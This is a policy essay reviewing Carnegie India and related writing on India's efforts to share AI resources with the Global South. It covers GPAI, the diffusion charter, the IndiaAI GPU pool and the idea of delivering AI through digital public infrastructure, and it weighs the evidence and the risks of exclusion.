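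One speaker, Mathieu Marcotte, who directed GPAI's expert centre in Montreal, said that governments often fail to carry out solutions they have agreed on, and blamed a lack of political will and too little support for developing countries. Chaudhuri rejected the idea that the AI agenda was already settled. He suggested giving specific problems to targeted groups, and recalled a Nigerian diplomat who wanted to know what practical benefits AI would bring. Anirudh Suri, an investor, came closest to proposing that resources be shared when he said that companies with computing power should open it to researchers and start-ups in the Global South.

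The declaration from that summit does not contain the phrase "collaborative AI" or refer to sharing computing power or datasets, even though India was chair. Five months later in Belgrade, GPAI (2024) listed "strategies to bridge global AI divides" in infrastructure, data and resources among its topics for analysis and best practice.

By February 2026, the co-chairs' list of key projects included live data on compute capacity, research on AI in agriculture, and a policy toolkit that GPAI is developing with non-member countries. India had wanted GPAI members to share compute, but GPAI was now measuring it instead. Agriculture at least remained a priority, and the toolkit could help governments that never join.

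### The diffusion charter

India returned to the subject at the AI Impact Summit, where it controlled the agenda and had a much larger group of countries to persuade. Saurabh Garg, the senior official in India's statistics ministry, chaired a working group of more than 30 countries on "democratizing AI resources". The notes to the Carnegie India podcast *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026) list the concerns raised in the group's consultations: concentrated compute, limited access to good data and dependence on foreign platforms.

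The group produced the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and MAITRI, a platform intended to connect governments and researchers with computing power, data and models. Nidhi Singh writes in Singh and colleagues' collection that twenty-five countries and international organisations endorsed the charter.

In the summit's final declaration, as published by the Indian Ministry of External Affairs, the signatories only "take note" of the charter as "a voluntary and non-binding framework". The podcast notes overstate this by describing the charter as a "collective commitment" adopted in the declaration. The governments that endorsed the charter itself went further, but the declaration has almost four times as many endorsements.

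The summit declaration made some progress on 2023 by recognising the importance of affordable access for "all countries", not only for the members of one partnership, but its signatories still have no duty to provide anything. MAITRI could therefore matter more than either text if governments or companies contribute chips, data or money to it. Garg says that the real work is only beginning.

### The Global AI Impact Commons

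Another working group at the summit created the Global AI Impact Commons, a public collection of accounts of AI projects that opened with more than 80 stories from over 30 countries. Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh assess the Commons in a chapter of Singh and colleagues' collection. They argue that developing countries face similar problems, such as overstretched health services and uneven schooling, but rarely learn from each other systematically, and that many promising tools never get past a trial.

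Each entry lists the project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed. The standard format lets a health or justice ministry compare tools before buying one.

Mittal and Singh's main example is Adalat AI, a transcription tool used in Indian courtrooms. They attribute its success to modest resource needs and to a common law tradition that India shares with several African countries, where pilots are under way. The shared legal tradition suggests that the tool might work in common law countries such as Kenya and Ghana, but this argument does not extend to Senegal or Mozambique, which have different legal systems. Until there are results from the pilots, it is reasonable to expect the tool to be useful in Africa, but too early to call it a "proven and scalable model" there, as Mittal and Singh do.

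They are more cautious about the Commons as a whole. Verifying new entries and updating old ones requires a permanent institution and steady funding. Without these, the collection will become an unreliable archive. They also want the Commons to include "failure stories" about projects that missed their goals, harmed users or closed down.

This second suggestion deserves more weight than they give it. A ministry that reads only about successes cannot tell how often similar tools fail. Another welfare department would learn more from Telangana's faulty welfare checks than from yet another success story. But governments and companies have little reason to submit their own failures, so the curators would probably have to look for them.

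### India's own compute pool

India has gone furthest in widening access at home. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth Rs 10,372 crore, or about $1.1 billion. Much of the money subsidises time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

Sharma and Munga (2026), who work in the Carnegie Endowment's technology and Africa programmes, which are separate from Carnegie India, describe the scheme in *South-South AI Collaboration*. Private companies bid to supply GPUs, which they then own and run. The government decides who may use them and at what price. Start-ups, researchers and universities receive a subsidy of up to 40 percent, and start-ups that build foundation models, large general models that others build on, pay nothing. In return, the companies that benefit must offer the government a stake of roughly 2 to 4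 percent.

The pool grew from about 18,700 GPUs to more than 38,000 by August 2026, at a subsidised price of around Rs 65 (70 US cents) an hour, according to Sahdev (2026) in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. By then the government had approved 237 projects and about 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If all 38,000 GPUs ran around the clock, they would use those hours in about ten days. This suggests spare capacity, although the total may leave out separate allocations for foundation models.

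Officials have since confirmed that demand is weak. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," one said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government therefore plans to encourage suppliers to sell time on their GPUs abroad at commercial rates. It is also seeking bids for another 10,000 GPUs and will buy five years of time on them in advance, to hand out as people apply. Buying in advance moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to the taxpayer. Even with the new GPUs, the pool would have fewer than half of the 100,000 India was aiming for by the end of 2026.

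Some people had anticipated the problem. In February 2024, Mohanty and Sahu advised the government to begin by measuring India's existing compute and future needs. At the July 2024 summit, Sunil Gupta of Yotta, which later became one of the suppliers, said that India could not have an AI industry without cheap GPUs, or a market for GPUs without an AI industry. The government has since provided cheap GPUs, but demand has been slower to follow.

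Sahdev thinks the mission has the wrong priorities. He cites an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, that puts compute subsidies at more than 40 percent of the budget. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without public money, but that nobody else will collect data in India's many languages. The weak demand supports his argument, but he neglects the risk that a foreign government can restrict chip sales, however cheap chips become.

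Poorer countries would find the scheme hard to copy. Sharma and Munga point out that India has a relatively large public budget, many technical specialists and enough market power to bargain with global suppliers. A small country may lack all of these. If even India struggles to keep its GPUs in use, a country with a few dozen AI start-ups would probably leave a larger share of its GPUs idle.

Sharma and Munga therefore recommend that smaller countries share facilities. South Africa's publicly owned Centre for High Performance Computing already serves researchers across southern Africa, and a regional fund could pay for more such centres. They also suggest that India's mission work with the Africa AI Council so that African start-ups and researchers can use shared compute.

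India's spare capacity makes that suggestion more practical than it was in February. Under the current plan, a start-up in Accra could rent an Indian GPU, but only at the same commercial rate as a bank in London. India could instead offer researchers in other developing countries some of the GPU hours it has already bought, at the price Indians pay. This would cost little while the chips are idle and would give India its first real example of collaborative AI.

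## Digital public infrastructure plus AI as a development model

India has more software than GPU time to offer other countries, and software is much cheaper to share, since an hour of GPU time used by a start-up in Accra is unavailable to anyone else. Carnegie India's authors were recommending India's digital public infrastructure (DPI) to other countries before they wrote much about AI. They have since combined the two subjects, proposing that developing countries deliver AI through DPI and benefit from it without building their own frontier models.

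### The DPI approach

Governments usually hire a company to build one complete system for one purpose, such as identity cards. The system often cannot exchange information with other systems, and the government depends on the same company for every upgrade. *What is the DPI Approach?* (Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri, 2023) recommends building a few shared components that many services can reuse. It defines the approach by its common design, governance partly written into code, and the participation of private companies, which build most of the services people see.

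India's instant payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), shows why the design relies on protocols, which are rules that let separate systems exchange messages. Because banks and apps all follow UPI's rules, a customer using Google's app can pay a shopkeeper who uses a rival app and a different bank. Indians made nearly 17 billion UPI payments in January 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *What the world can learn from India's inclusive AI journey* (2025). UPI also illustrates federated data, since each bank keeps its own customers' accounts instead of storing them in a central database.

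Aadhaar, India's identity system, gives each resident a number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. It serves more than 1.4 billion people, and banks and welfare offices can use it to verify people's identities. Aadhaar fits the principle of federated data less well, because the state keeps the biometric records in a central database.

Consent is the other main safeguard. Through India's system for exchanging financial data, a lender can get a borrower's statements from her bank only with her digital permission, so the software automatically enforces a legal duty. Massally and colleagues add that regulators can influence outcomes more directly by adjusting a protocol than by issuing a regulation. This is efficient, but a change in code may attract less public scrutiny than a change in the law.

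### Ready-made packages for smaller countries

India had the money and engineers to build Aadhaar from scratch, which few small countries have. In *The Future of Digital Public Infrastructure*, Varma, Matthan and colleagues (2024) describe the usual process: a government hires a consultant, writes specifications, invites bids and chooses a supplier before it builds anything. Reaching the pilot stage can take one to three years and a large investment. More than 75 jurisdictions have under a million people, so they have little chance of spreading the cost across a large population.

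The authors propose "DPI as a packaged Solution", or DaaS. A country would receive open-source software with model contracts, policy templates and training. Certified companies would compete to install and support it, while the country kept control of its copy and data and could later switch to a custom system. The authors believe a pilot could start within three to six months.

The comparison favours the package because the package's time is counted only after a country has chosen a use and found a ministry to sponsor it, while the authors' estimate of two to three years for custom building includes winning political support. They call the proposal a thought experiment and cite interest from experts in 25 countries, not results from completed pilots. Three of the four authors, including Aadhaar's former chief architect, Pramod Varma, had helped build India's systems and were advising other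 governments.

### Three ways of joining DPI and AI

Neither of these texts discusses AI. Later writers connect it to DPI in three ways, which need different evidence.

One claim is that AI can improve services that already run on DPI. Sharma and Munga, writing elsewhere in the Carnegie Endowment, make this claim most clearly. They suggest adding AI tools to shared identity, payment and data systems to check eligibility, direct requests to the right office or translate for users. Each agency could then build on the same systems.

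Carnegie India has published a related argument by two outside authors from the EkStep Foundation, where Varma is chief technology officer. In *AI Adoption Journey for Population Scale*, Kapoor and Lall (2026) ask why so many AI pilots fail. In their opening example, a government department tries an AI assistant, but a month later staff still follow the old process because nobody trusts the new one. Kapoor and Lall advise planners to specify who will use a tool, what problem it solves and how it will grow beyond a pilot. Many projects also need the same supporting work, including data access, speech recognition, staff training and safeguards. They want institutions to build these "horizontal enablers" once and reuse them. This is close to the logic of DPI, although they do not use the term.

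The second claim is that DPI can give AI developers data, with people's consent, and a way to reach users. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025), a Carnegie India paper, supports a version of the claim about data. Suri observes that India's digital systems generate large amounts of data but that much of it lies in silos, so he proposes new data exchanges with consent rules modelled on DPI. He treats DPI mainly as an example of how to organise data, because its existing records are not ready for AI.

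The third claim is that governments can provide computing power, datasets and models as DPI. This is chiefly the Indian government's view. GovInsider's *India looks towards a DPI approach to open up AI infrastructure* describes a government white paper that treats all three as shared building blocks, and a data exchange in Telangana that combines public, academic and private datasets. Konark Bhandari, in Singh and colleagues' collection, calls the white paper thoughtful but says it deals with access within India, not India's access to the world's compute. Compute is also harder to share than payment software because each additional heavy user requires more GPUs.

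"DPI plus AI" is shorthand for several people's views, and these authors don't use the phrase themselves. The nearest is "DPI for AI", which Bhandari (2026) uses in *Build, Not Buy* to describe the government's approach, while questioning whether it will work.

### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a farmer in Maharashtra phones a helpline and asks in Marathi why her last support payment did not arrive.

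| Step | What should happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A code sent to her phone confirms who she is | The code goes to an old number |
| Data exchange | With her consent, the helpline retrieves her land and payment records | The land is still in her late husband's name |
| AI model | It interprets her question and explains that her bank account is closed | It misunderstands her and says she is not eligible |
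| Payment | The money reaches her new account | The money goes to someone else's account |

A service that needs every step to work can exclude many people even if each step rarely fails. In a hypothetical case where each of four steps succeeded for 98 percent of farmers, and the failures were unrelated, all four would succeed for about 92 percent (0.98⁴). India had issued 84.8 million digital farmer IDs by February 2026, according to a written answer in the Parliament of India, so the other 8 percent would be nearly seven million people.

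A mistake by the AI model may also be the hardest to notice. A farmer who receives no money knows something is wrong, but she may give up if the model confidently explains that she is not eligible. Charukeshi Bhatt warns in Singh and colleagues' collection that models trained on few languages can give fluent answers based on the wrong context, which users may be unable to check. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), reports that developers of a service for Telugu-speaking farmers found that existing models often lacked knowledge of local crops and gave generic answers.

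Kapoor and Lall answer part of this concern. They want designers to decide in advance when a person should take over and who is accountable for a mistake. They also describe MahaVISTAAR, a farm-advice service in Maharashtra that answers spoken questions in Marathi or Hindi and cites its data sources. An adviser can use these sources to check an answer, but a farmer who cannot read would still need someone to call.

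Services like the one in the example already exist. ThePrint reported that farmers in Haryana were using Jugalbandi, a government-backed chatbot, to apply for pensions and restart payments that had stopped.

### Sixteen million farmers

In December 2025, Rudra Chaudhuri said that 16 million Indian farmers were receiving AI-driven guidance on crop decisions in 19 or 20 languages. The figure appears in a report by the news agency ANI, published in Lokmat Times as *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025). The report does not name the service or give a source for the number.

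Official figures for two large services do not match Chaudhuri's. According to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, the Kisan e-Mitra chatbot had answered more than 9.3 million queries in 11 languages by December 2025. A separate pilot sent AI-based monsoon forecasts by text message to 38.8 million farmers. Chaudhuri may have meant another programme or a total for several, but the report does not include enough detail to tell.

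In any case, his number counts farmers who receive guidance. It does not show whether they followed it, harvested more or earned more. Other figures have similar limits. Wadhwani AI, which lists Kisan e-Mitra among its solutions, reports more than five million grievances "solved", but that total does not show how many farmers received money they were owed. In one survey, 74 percent of farmers rated the FarmerChat service's guidance favourably. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, describes this as evidence of "strong impact", but farmers may like advice that makes no difference to their harvest.

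The monsoon pilot comes closer to measuring a benefit. The forecasts led between 31 and 52 percent of the farmers surveyed to change when they sowed or prepared their land. Showing whether these changes helped the farmers would require a comparison with similar farmers who received no forecast. A benefit would also be stronger evidence for forecasting than for DPI, since sending text messages takes little more than a list of phone numbers.

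The evidence of what DPI can do without AI is firmer. According to the Parliament of India, Maharashtra used AgriStack, a set of digital farm records, in paying more than Rs 14,000 crore (about $1.5 billion) to 8.9 million farmers for crop losses in the 2025 monsoon season. That is a real benefit, although the figure does not show how much of the money would have reached farmers under the old system. IFPRI's *From Pilots to Proof* (2026) similarly distinguishes India's AI competitiveness, which a Stanford University index ranks third in the world, from outcomes, which the ranking does not measure.

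### Exclusion, surveillance and private control

Massally and colleagues acknowledge that DPI can "exclude and surveil people". To reduce this danger, they propose storing data in many places, building privacy into the design and letting people decide who sees their records. Varma and colleagues add that independent experts can inspect open-source code and audit each country's system.

These measures deal better with surveillance than with exclusion. Open code would not have helped the widow in Telangana, who needed an official to recheck her case. Consent is also a weak protection when people must give it to receive food or a pension.

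AI adds to the difficulty because reading a language model's code seldom explains a particular answer, whereas inspecting ordinary software can reveal the rule behind a decision. AI developers also want large collections of data, while the DPI approach tries to keep data dispersed. Suri wants the government to open more of its datasets, including health records and UPI transactions. He recommends anonymity, consent and access rules, but people who agreed to a payment or a medical test did not necessarily agree to have their data used to train an AI model. Gateway House's *DPI for AI in India* also identifies the problem of how to find new uses for public-system data without weakening the safeguards on its collection and use.

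Private control is a separate objection. In *The Economic Case for Digital Public Infrastructure*, another Carnegie India essay, Gupta and Rai (2024) warn that the payments market can concentrate around one provider, because a payment system becomes more useful as more people join. They recommend open access and competition rules. Massally and colleagues would also have independent bodies control the technical standards, to keep powerful companies from capturing those standards. But the three payment apps that Varma and colleagues name as examples, from Google, WhatsApp and Walmart-owned PhonePe, all belong to American companies.

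UPI limits that power because a dissatisfied customer can change apps and keep the same bank account. Switching AI models is harder. A helpline that replaces its model has to retest its answers in every language. Kapoor and Lall list getting consistent answers from different models as a recurring problem. Bhandari thinks large AI companies could also bundle their models with their own apps or with telephone contracts, putting local developers at a disadvantage. A public payment system does little to prevent this if the same few companies supply the AI.

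### Countries without India's capacity

Sharma and Munga point out that India's digital public infrastructure took more than a decade of political effort. A country without digital IDs or reliable land records cannot simply add AI. The package that Varma and colleagues propose would help with software and procurement, but it would not correct the land records or persuade officials to use the system.

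Proponents reply that later adopters can move faster. In a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI*, Nandan Nilekani said that rolling out an AI service took nine months in Maharashtra, three months in Ethiopia and three weeks at Amul, an Indian dairy cooperative. He wants 100 such "diffusion pathways" by 2030. The Ethiopian figure suggests that some of the work carries over to a much poorer country. Amul is weaker evidence because it is a large Indian organisation that already serves farmers. A quick launch also does not guarantee that people will keep using a service, which is why Kapoor and Lall recommend counting tools that work reliably in daily use.

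Their essay also shows what remains to be done in each country. Keyzom Ngodup Massally of the UN Development Programme, who co-wrote the 2023 essay on DPI, told them that African innovators lacked suitable local-language models, affordable compute and pricing that worked with mobile money. India's software may help with payments, but it does not supply models for local languages such as Hausa.

### Applications or foundations

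Carnegie India's writers also disagree about how far India itself should rely on this model. In Singh and colleagues' collection, Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh call the debate over large language models important but "not the most relevant for the Global South". They want a balance between developing frontier models and using AI well within existing budgets and institutions, though their chapter concentrates on use. Chaudhuri likewise told ANI that India was focusing on what AI could do now for farmers, patients and students.

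Suri thinks this is too little for a country that wants to lead in AI. He would add a competitiveness strategy to India's "AI for All" policy, and sees the main gaps in talent, data and research. Nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, and by 2022 only about a fifth stayed. India spends about 0.6 percent of GDP on research and development, compared with 3 to 4 percent in leading countries. The IndiaAI Mission set aside about Rs 4,500 crore for computing infrastructure but only Rs 990 crore for its first three research centres, or roughly $7 million a year for each.

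Some of his remedies would serve India better than its neighbours. He suggests a visa to attract scientists and engineers from regions including South Asia and Africa, so that India can "benefit from the brain drain" there. This may be good for India, but it would take specialists from countries that need them to run their own DPI.

Bhandari objects to a different assumption, that India will always be able to buy foreign chips and use foreign models. He recalls the limits on chip purchases that the American government announced in January 2025 and later withdrew, but could bring back. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about forty organisations, none of them Indian, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. The American government later ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to another model, Fable 5. An Indian service built on such a model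 could stop working because of an American government decision.

He applies the same reasoning to "DPI for AI". Good rules for sharing compute do not make it cheap if India has to import the chips at world prices. He compares this to subsidising buses on an expensive toll road. He wants India to make something the leading AI powers need instead of relying on applications that run on other countries' infrastructure. His main candidate is advanced packaging, which places memory close to processors so that data moves faster. Some of the parts require only older manufacturing methods, and he expects fewer problems with export controls.

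Bhandari is right about the dependence, but packaging would give India bargaining power but not independence, because India would still need foreign chips and the best foreign models. His argument about cost also fits the present poorly, since India's subsidised GPUs are already cheap and still underused. Suri's concern about talent and data better explains the underuse. Many public services also do not need a frontier model. A farm helpline could run on a smaller open model, which a foreign government cannot switch off once India has its own copy.

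Smaller countries cannot afford Suri's research centres or Bhandari's chip industry on their own, but Sharma and Munga describe foundations that these countries could build together. More than thirty institutions in Latin America and the Caribbean are pooling over eight terabytes of text and other data for a regional model, LatAm-GPT, while keeping ownership of what they contribute. In South Africa, developers built InkubaLM, a compact model for languages including Swahili, Hausa and Zulu. It needs far less compute than the large commercial models. Neither model has yet been proven in wide use, but a health ministry could combine a model of this kind with digital public infrastructure and depend less on both India and the United States.
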